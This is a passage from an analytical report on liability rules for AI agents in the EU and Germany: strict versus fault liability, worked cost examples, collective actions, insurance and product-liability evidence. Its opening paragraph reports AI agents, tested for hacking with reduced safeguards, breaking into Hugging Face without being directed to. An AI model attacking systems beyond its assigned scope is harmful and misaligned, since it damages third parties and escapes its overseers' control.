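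Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also suggested new liability rules. According to Stanciuc, who cites a report by Politico, the proposal is aimed at developers of models that can hack without human direction. He made it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

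Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI. It might also lead AI companies to compete with their own customers, because a developer liable for whatever other firms do with its model may well prefer to offer the finished service itself.

A rule based on what a model can do would avoid one weakness of the 2022 text. An unreleased model may have no intended purpose that makes it high-risk, but its developer can test whether it can break into a server. Such a rule could cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the 2024 Directive leaves out because Hugging Face is a company and the break-in happened during a test. It would help the owner of the deleted photos only if her agent ran on a model powerful enough to be covered and the liability extended beyond cyberattacks.

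## What each regime rewards in safety engineering

Liability rules can influence how a vendor builds its agent, because the vendor can compare the price of a safeguard with the compensation it expects to pay without one. Its choice may differ between the 2024 Directive, under which even a careful vendor pays for harm caused by a defect, and a fault rule like the one behind the withdrawn proposal.

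### Care under strict liability and under a fault rule

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes a firm that spends x on care. If p(x) is the remaining chance of an accident and h is the harm, the total cost to society is:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care minimizes the sum of what a firm spends on care and the expected cost of the harm it causes. A firm that always pays for that harm bears the whole sum, so it has a reason to choose that level. Under a fault rule, it pays for harm only if its care falls below a standard set by the court. Once it meets the standard, spending more on care does not reduce the damages it owes.

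The table applies this to a vendor whose agent causes 100 data losses a year, each costing €1,500. The figures are illustrative and assume that every victim recovers the full loss whenever the vendor is liable. Under the fault rule in the last column, courts require only a confirmation step before deletions.

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Losses left | Vendor's total cost, strict liability | Vendor's total cost, fault rule |
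|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Confirmation step | €20,000 | 50 | €95,000 | €20,000 |
| Undo function | €50,000 | 10 | €65,000 | €50,000 |
| Undo function and extra tests | €80,000 | 6 | €89,000 | €80,000 |

The vendor builds the undo function under strict liability but stops at the confirmation step under the fault rule, even though spending another €30,000 would prevent a further €60,000 of harm. If courts required the undo function, the vendor would build it under either rule.

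A fault rule works well only if courts know how much care is best. Under strict liability, as Shavell points out, courts need to measure only the harm. Some care is also hard for a court to observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or how patiently an engineer follows up an odd test result. A firm that pays for all accidents has a reason to take such care anyway.

The fault rule also doesn't encourage a careful firm to limit a risky activity. An undo function still leaves 10 losses a year, and a vendor that doesn't pay for them has no financial reason to consider whether its agent should delete files unattended.

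Competition could fill some of these gaps if customers knew which agents were safe. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to pay for the cleaning. Most buyers of desktop agents likewise cannot compare how often different agents delete the wrong files.

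Random errors make fault harder to assess. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) give an example in which a firm can reduce the risk of a €1 million accident to 1% at best, but a careless firm runs a 5% risk. Four fifths of that risk comes from carelessness, so after an accident the careless firm would pay €800,000 under their version of a fault rule and €1 million under strict liability. In theory both rules lead to the same care, but under strict liability a court doesn't need to know either percentage. They therefore prefer strict liability for rare failures that harm many people at once.

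Courts seldom divide damages by probability like this. Under the withdrawn proposal, a court could have presumed that the firm's carelessness led to the harmful output, and the firm might have owed the full €1 million. A firm just below the required standard would have paid far more than one just above it, so firms would have had a strong reason to meet the standard but only a weak reason to exceed it.

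The 2024 Directive also falls short of pure strict liability, because a vendor pays nothing if its agent was not defective. Buiten and colleagues note that some scholars regard this as fault-based liability in substance. If courts look for a missing safeguard, a vendor that has added every reasonable safeguard may owe nothing for the 10 remaining losses. However, the standard rises over time while the vendor can update the agent, and the vendor has to disprove the defect when a malfunction is obvious. The Directive therefore probably rewards continued improvement more than a fault rule would, but less than the strict liability column suggests.

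### What data losses cost a vendor

In practice, many victims never claim, and some who do will lose. A vendor's expected cost is therefore roughly:

harms × share of victims who claim × chance of losing × average award

Suppose 20% of the 100 victims claim and the vendor has a 70% chance of losing each case. At €1,500 per award, the vendor's expected cost is €21,000 a year. An undo function that prevents 90% of the losses would save it €18,900 but cost €50,000, so the liability alone would not justify building it. If a collective action raised the share who claim to 80%, the expected cost would be €84,000 and the undo function would save €75,600. The function would pay for itself once about 53% of victims claimed.

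Serious injuries change the calculation. Ten injuries at €400,000 each, with 80% of victims claiming and the same chance of losing, have an expected cost of €2.24 million. A €50,000 safeguard would be worth buying even if it prevented only one injury in 40. A vendor that considers only liability will therefore spend far more on safeguards for an agent that controls an insulin pump than for one that tidies files.

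Disclosure and presumptions can affect every factor except the number of harms. More victims will claim if they expect to see the trace, and more of them will win if the court presumes a defect. If only 5% claimed without these rules and the vendor lost 40% of the cases, its expected cost would be €3,000, and the rise to €21,000 would come entirely from easier proof.

The average award will probably change least, because it depends on the loss. Disclosure may still raise it in some cases, for instance by showing that the user was not at fault. If each of the 14 lost cases also costs the vendor €1,000 in court and lawyers' fees, its total rises from €21,000 to €35,000.

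Wagner expects that the award for private data will often be lower than €1,500. The Directive would have let Germany provide compensation for non-material harm from lost data, but the German government's bill doesn't do so. Wagner approves, because German law doesn't compensate owners for the sentimental value of damaged property either.

That is consistent, but it weakens the incentive to protect the files people care about most. If half the victims lost irreplaceable photos and could recover no damages, the €21,000 would fall to €10,500.

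### Collective actions

A 2020 EU directive requires member states to let qualified organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including over product liability. In Germany, consumer associations have been able to seek compensation this way since October 2023. They must plausibly show that at least 50 consumers may be affected, and the consumers have to register.

The 80% in the example is optimistic for Germany, where people must register to join a collective action. More than 400,000 people joined an earlier type of collective case against Volkswagen over manipulated diesel engines, although about 2.4 million cars in Germany were affected. The Netherlands comes closer to 80% because collective actions there generally include residents unless they opt out.

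The business chamber DIHK expects the reform to encourage collective actions because it removes the €500 that claimants had to bear themselves and makes proof easier, and because outside investors finance lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. But German law limits the investor's share to 10%. On 100 losses of €1,500, the investor would receive at most €15,000, which would hardly cover the cost of examining the case. If a faulty update erased the files of 100,000 people and each lost €1,500, the share could reach €15 million.

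The claims in a German collective action must be essentially alike. This is easy to show if a default setting erased everyone's backups, but harder if a model misread 100 different requests. Collective actions are therefore likely to put most pressure on vendors to prevent mass failures with a common cause.

### When safety depends on two firms

An agent's safety often depends on both its vendor and the developer of its model. Buiten and colleagues consider a case in which a €1 million accident has a 3% chance of happening if both firms take care and a 5% chance if either does not. Care by both firms therefore reduces the expected harm by €20,000.

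Suppose this care would cost the vendor €12,000 and the developer €5,000. It is worth taking, because the total of €17,000 is less than the €20,000 in expected damages it would avoid. But if the firms split any damages equally, the vendor saves only €10,000 and has no reason to spend €12,000. The paper suggests charging each firm €400,000 after an accident, based on the harm its own carelessness adds. A court would need to know the accident probabilities to do this.

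A more practical remedy in the same paper lets a firm prove its own care in court and makes a firm without such proof pay in full. German law already comes fairly close, because it divides the cost between liable firms mainly by how far each caused the damage. This gives both firms a reason to keep test results and to agree in their contract who stores which part of the trace.

Making the developer liable may not change anyone's spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer whose customers build products on its AI. Liability encourages the developer to spend on safety, but also reduces the profits that pay for it. In one version of the model, the developer charges higher access fees, and investment in safety stays the same. This seems most likely where the developer has little influence on the final product. A developer that can remove a dangerous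 tendency from its AI might find that cheaper than paying for the resulting accidents.

### Traces and pre-release tests

Traces are worth more to a vendor whose agent is less often to blame, so they reward safer vendors. Suppose 20 people each claim €1,500 and, without traces, each has an even chance of winning. The vendor then expects to pay €15,000. If traces let the court decide every case correctly, the vendor pays €7,500 if its agent was to blame in five cases and €22,500 if it was to blame in 15.

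The same is true under a fault rule, but only if someone can use the trace. The withdrawn proposal would have rewarded good records mainly for high-risk systems, where courts could have ordered firms to disclose and preserve them. The vendor of an ordinary desktop agent would have kept traces mostly to prove that it had taken care. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of how a person and an AI system interacted is unavailable, because a court can then hardly tell who was at fault.

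The court's power to demand evidence in an understandable form may also influence design. In the United States, lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that this duty may lead lenders to prefer models that are easier to interpret, and that it has created a market for suitable tools. The effect on agents will probably be weaker, because a lender must explain every refusal, while a vendor has to produce a readable timeline only after someone sues and the court asks for one. Still, building a good export function once would be cheaper than having engineers reconstruct each run.

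Under the 2024 Directive, pre-release tests help a vendor mainly by preventing accidents. If another 1,000 test runs cost €2,000 and would probably save €4,500 in compensation, they are worth running even if every competitor stops earlier. Under a fault rule, the vendor could stop once it had tested as much as the courts require. The withdrawn proposal would therefore have rewarded testing that a court recognised as adequate. *Operational Agency* similarly treats logs and risk assessments as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care.

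### Permissions, confirmations and reversible actions

A vendor can prevent some accidents by restricting what the agent can do. An agent that cannot set the heating below 12°C will not normally freeze a pipe by choosing a low temperature. The 2024 Directive rewards building such a limit into the software, because stating it only in the manual neither prevents the accident nor excludes liability.

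The withdrawn proposal would also have given deployers a reason to restrict an agent's permissions, whereas the 2024 Directive does little to influence how they use it. *Liability Rules for AI Related Harm* (2022) stresses that the people involved need suitable incentives as long as AI systems are not fully autonomous.

Confirmation steps are easy to add, and the 2024 Directive rewards them when they prevent harm. Under the withdrawn proposal, the vendor of a high-risk system could have cited them as part of the human oversight that the AI Act requires. But under the Act, the people overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, so a confirmation button that everyone clicks automatically would have been a poor defence.

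Reversible deletion is probably the best investment for a vendor worried about liability under the 2024 Directive. If an agent moves photos to a recycle bin and their owner can restore them for free, she has no financial loss to claim. An agent that controls physical devices can cause damage that software cannot reverse, such as a burst pipe, so it needs limits that prevent the damage.

The 2024 Directive does not reward an undo function for payments, because it does not cover the loss of money alone. A 24-hour delay before transfers to new recipients might have saved the €9,000 in variant C, but the vendor would have gained nothing from it under the Directive. The withdrawn proposal could have rewarded the delay in states such as France, whose fault rules compensate lost money. In Germany, the vendor's main reasons to add it are contract law and the wish to keep customers.

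### Updates and incident records

The 2024 Directive rewards fast fixes and cautious releases, because a vendor that can update its agent is liable for both missing safety updates and faulty ones. For example, an update might destroy files for one in every 1,000 users, at an average loss of €1,500 each. Releasing it to a million users at once would cause 1,000 losses, or €1.5 million of harm. If the vendor instead sends it to 1% of them first and stops after complaints arrive, about 10 people lose files and the harm is €15,000.

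Under the withdrawn proposal, a provider's failure to correct a high-risk system promptly would have made it easier for the victim to prove causation. For other agents, any duty to update would have depended on national law. German courts already expect manufacturers to monitor products after sale, so a vendor there would have risked liability by ignoring complaints.

Incident records help a vendor find the common cause of several accidents, but they may also help claimants. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied a US reporting system for problems with medical devices. The regulator normally published such reports, but between 1999 and 2019 it kept reports on 100 product categories in a separate, undisclosed database. Whether reports were published substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits.

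A list of deletion errors is less likely to attract claims if the vendor doesn't publish it, but a claimant who has sued can request it under the 2024 Directive. The vendor should still keep the list, because it is liable for defects whether or not it knew about them, and only fixing them reduces harm. Under the withdrawn proposal's fault rule, knowing about a danger and not fixing it could itself have made the vendor liable, so an incident record would have helped the vendor only if it also acted on the record.

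### Reducing liability without reducing harm

A vendor could respond to disclosure by recording less. This is most tempting when its agent makes many mistakes, as the trace example shows. Under current law, a vendor that never kept a record does not always face a presumption against it. But the vendor would also lose its best evidence against unfounded claims, and its engineers would find errors harder to fix. For agents launched from 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's logging requirements may make it harder to record less.

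Some firms may avoid writing risks down because a court might later order them to disclose the documents, such as an engineer's email noting that the agent could erase backups. DIHK warns that a failed test can count against a company unless the records also show what the company changed afterwards. The sensible response is to keep more complete records. Leaving risks unrecorded helps a firm little under the 2024 Directive, because ignorance of a discoverable defect is no defence. It could help more under a fault rule, where a claimant may need the engineer's email to prove that the firm ignored a known danger.

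Vendors may also hesitate to improve a product during a lawsuit. According to Galasso and Luo, US lawyers recommend caution because a new design can be used as evidence that the old one was defective. The 2024 Directive reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a later improvement does not prove a defect on its own. Delay is also unwise if the old version keeps causing accidents that lead to further claims.

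Selling only to businesses would spare a vendor many claims over data, because companies cannot sue under the 2024 Directive and the vendor has more freedom to limit its liability to them by contract. The vendor could still face claims from private people harmed by a business customer's agent. If an agent sold to a property manager lets a tenant's flat freeze, for example, the tenant can claim from the vendor for damaged belongings. The withdrawn proposal would have made this strategy less attractive, because companies could have used its rules too.

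A vendor can also save money by adding confirmation requests that nobody reads. Suppose it adds a vague request before every action, and courts reduce the average award from €1,500 to €1,000 because the users clicked "yes". Its expected cost falls from €21,000 to €14,000, although the agent deletes just as many photos. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which the person who approves the last step can be held liable but the designer of the faulty component cannot. Judges can prevent this by reducing an award only if the request gave the user a real chance to notice the danger.

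### Evidence from aircraft and medical devices

Studies of products other than AI agents give mixed evidence on whether liability improves safety. These studies concern American law, under which injury lawsuits can lead to very large awards.

A study of small aircraft suggests that liability can increase accidents. A 1994 US law exempted manufacturers from most claims over small planes once the planes were 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this age limit to study how owners and pilots responded. The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a reduction of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's account of the work, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). The manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the change had to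 come mainly from the people who owned and flew them.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found a different mechanism in aviation. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which the study links to a 90% fall in sales of new planes. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

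The result about pilots probably doesn't apply well to agents. Pilots can prevent many accidents, but users have little control over which folder an agent deletes. They can keep backups, but they already have a good reason to, because the law doesn't compensate for sentimental value. The vendor also keeps control of its agent through updates, unlike the maker of a 20-year-old plane. The finding about prices is more relevant. If liability made commercial agents much more expensive, some people might assemble their own from volunteers' software, with fewer safeguards and perhaps nobody to sue. But an extra cost of €21,000 spread over 100,000 customers would be only 21 cents each.

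Medical devices provide the best evidence on innovation. In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced major lawsuits over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. Its competitors also filed fewer applications, but the drop was smaller. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered after they ended. The study found no slowdown in patenting. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits appeared to be safer than earlier ones.

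These findings suggest that liability does not stop innovation altogether. A delay of several years would still be serious for agents, since vendors replace them much faster than manufacturers replace heart valve models. But vendors can usually release a fix without seeking approval, and most data losses are too small to occupy a company for seven years.

Liability did more damage to innovation when it reached suppliers. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material, and other suppliers began to withdraw from the market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting for other types of implant then fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.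 The study estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefits of fewer accidents.

The study says the same thing could happen in AI, because large suppliers serve many small firms that may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Model developers fit this description. But DuPont earned only a small part of its revenue from implants, while agents are central to the business of many developers. A developer is therefore more likely to forbid certain uses, such as controlling medical devices, than to stop supplying vendors altogether.

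Other research found that liability encouraged innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, in which large US firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. This could partly reflect the kind of products those firms made. Galasso and Luo's earlier work found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, which suggests that liability had created demand for safer devices. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* also calls the record mixed. It accepts that liability sometimes leads to new safety measures, but warns of a possible bias against new products with unfamiliar risks, even if those products are safer overall.

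A court that judges an AI agent's strange mistake against an ideal computer program, rather than against the mistakes people make when they clean up their own disks, could discourage a useful product. The evidence supports holding vendors liable for errors they can prevent at reasonable cost much more strongly than it supports holding them liable for every error.

### Insurance

A vendor that insures its liability pays a premium instead of most awards, so its incentives depend on how the insurer sets the premium. In the example with 80% of victims claiming, an undo function reduces the expected cost from €84,000 to €8,400. The vendor still has a reason to build this function if the insurer can verify it and lowers the premium for it, but much less reason if every vendor pays the same premium. Buiten and colleagues warn that compulsory insurance can have this effect, although it would help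 victims when a small firm goes bankrupt.

Insurers can influence safety only where someone may be liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the scope of liability determines how far insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that covers only claims under the 2024 Directive has little reason to ask about safeguards against the theft of money or the deletion of company databases. In states where national law compensates such harms, the withdrawn proposal might have given insurers more reason to ask about them.

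Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the standard insurance wording company Verisk, became available for general liability policies in the United States. One version excludes injury, property damage and harm from advertising, while another excludes only harm from advertising. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

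Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It could pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and caused a loss. Such a policy rewards regular measurement, because the vendor needs to know how well its product worked at the start. It is less useful for an agent whose overall performance has not dropped but which occasionally deletes the wrong folder.

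German vendors should check whether their insurance covers claims over deleted or altered data. The insurance industry's model terms for general business liability have long excluded many of these claims, and software firms usually buy separate IT liability cover. Nicolas warns that the new German act may leave gaps in existing business policies and urges brokers to act now.

The price of this cover is hard to predict. In its January 2026 response to the bill, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the German insurers' association GDV expects more lawsuits, and longer and more complicated ones, but says their effect cannot yet be quantified in detail. It also wants to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects so that the risks remain insurable.

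An insurer should probably worry more about one defect that affects many customers at once. It can plan for 100 separate data losses a year, but an update that erases private files for 100,000 people could lead to claims of €150 million. Insurers therefore have good reason to limit the total they will pay for a single faulty version and to charge less if the vendor releases updates in stages and can switch off file deletion remotely.
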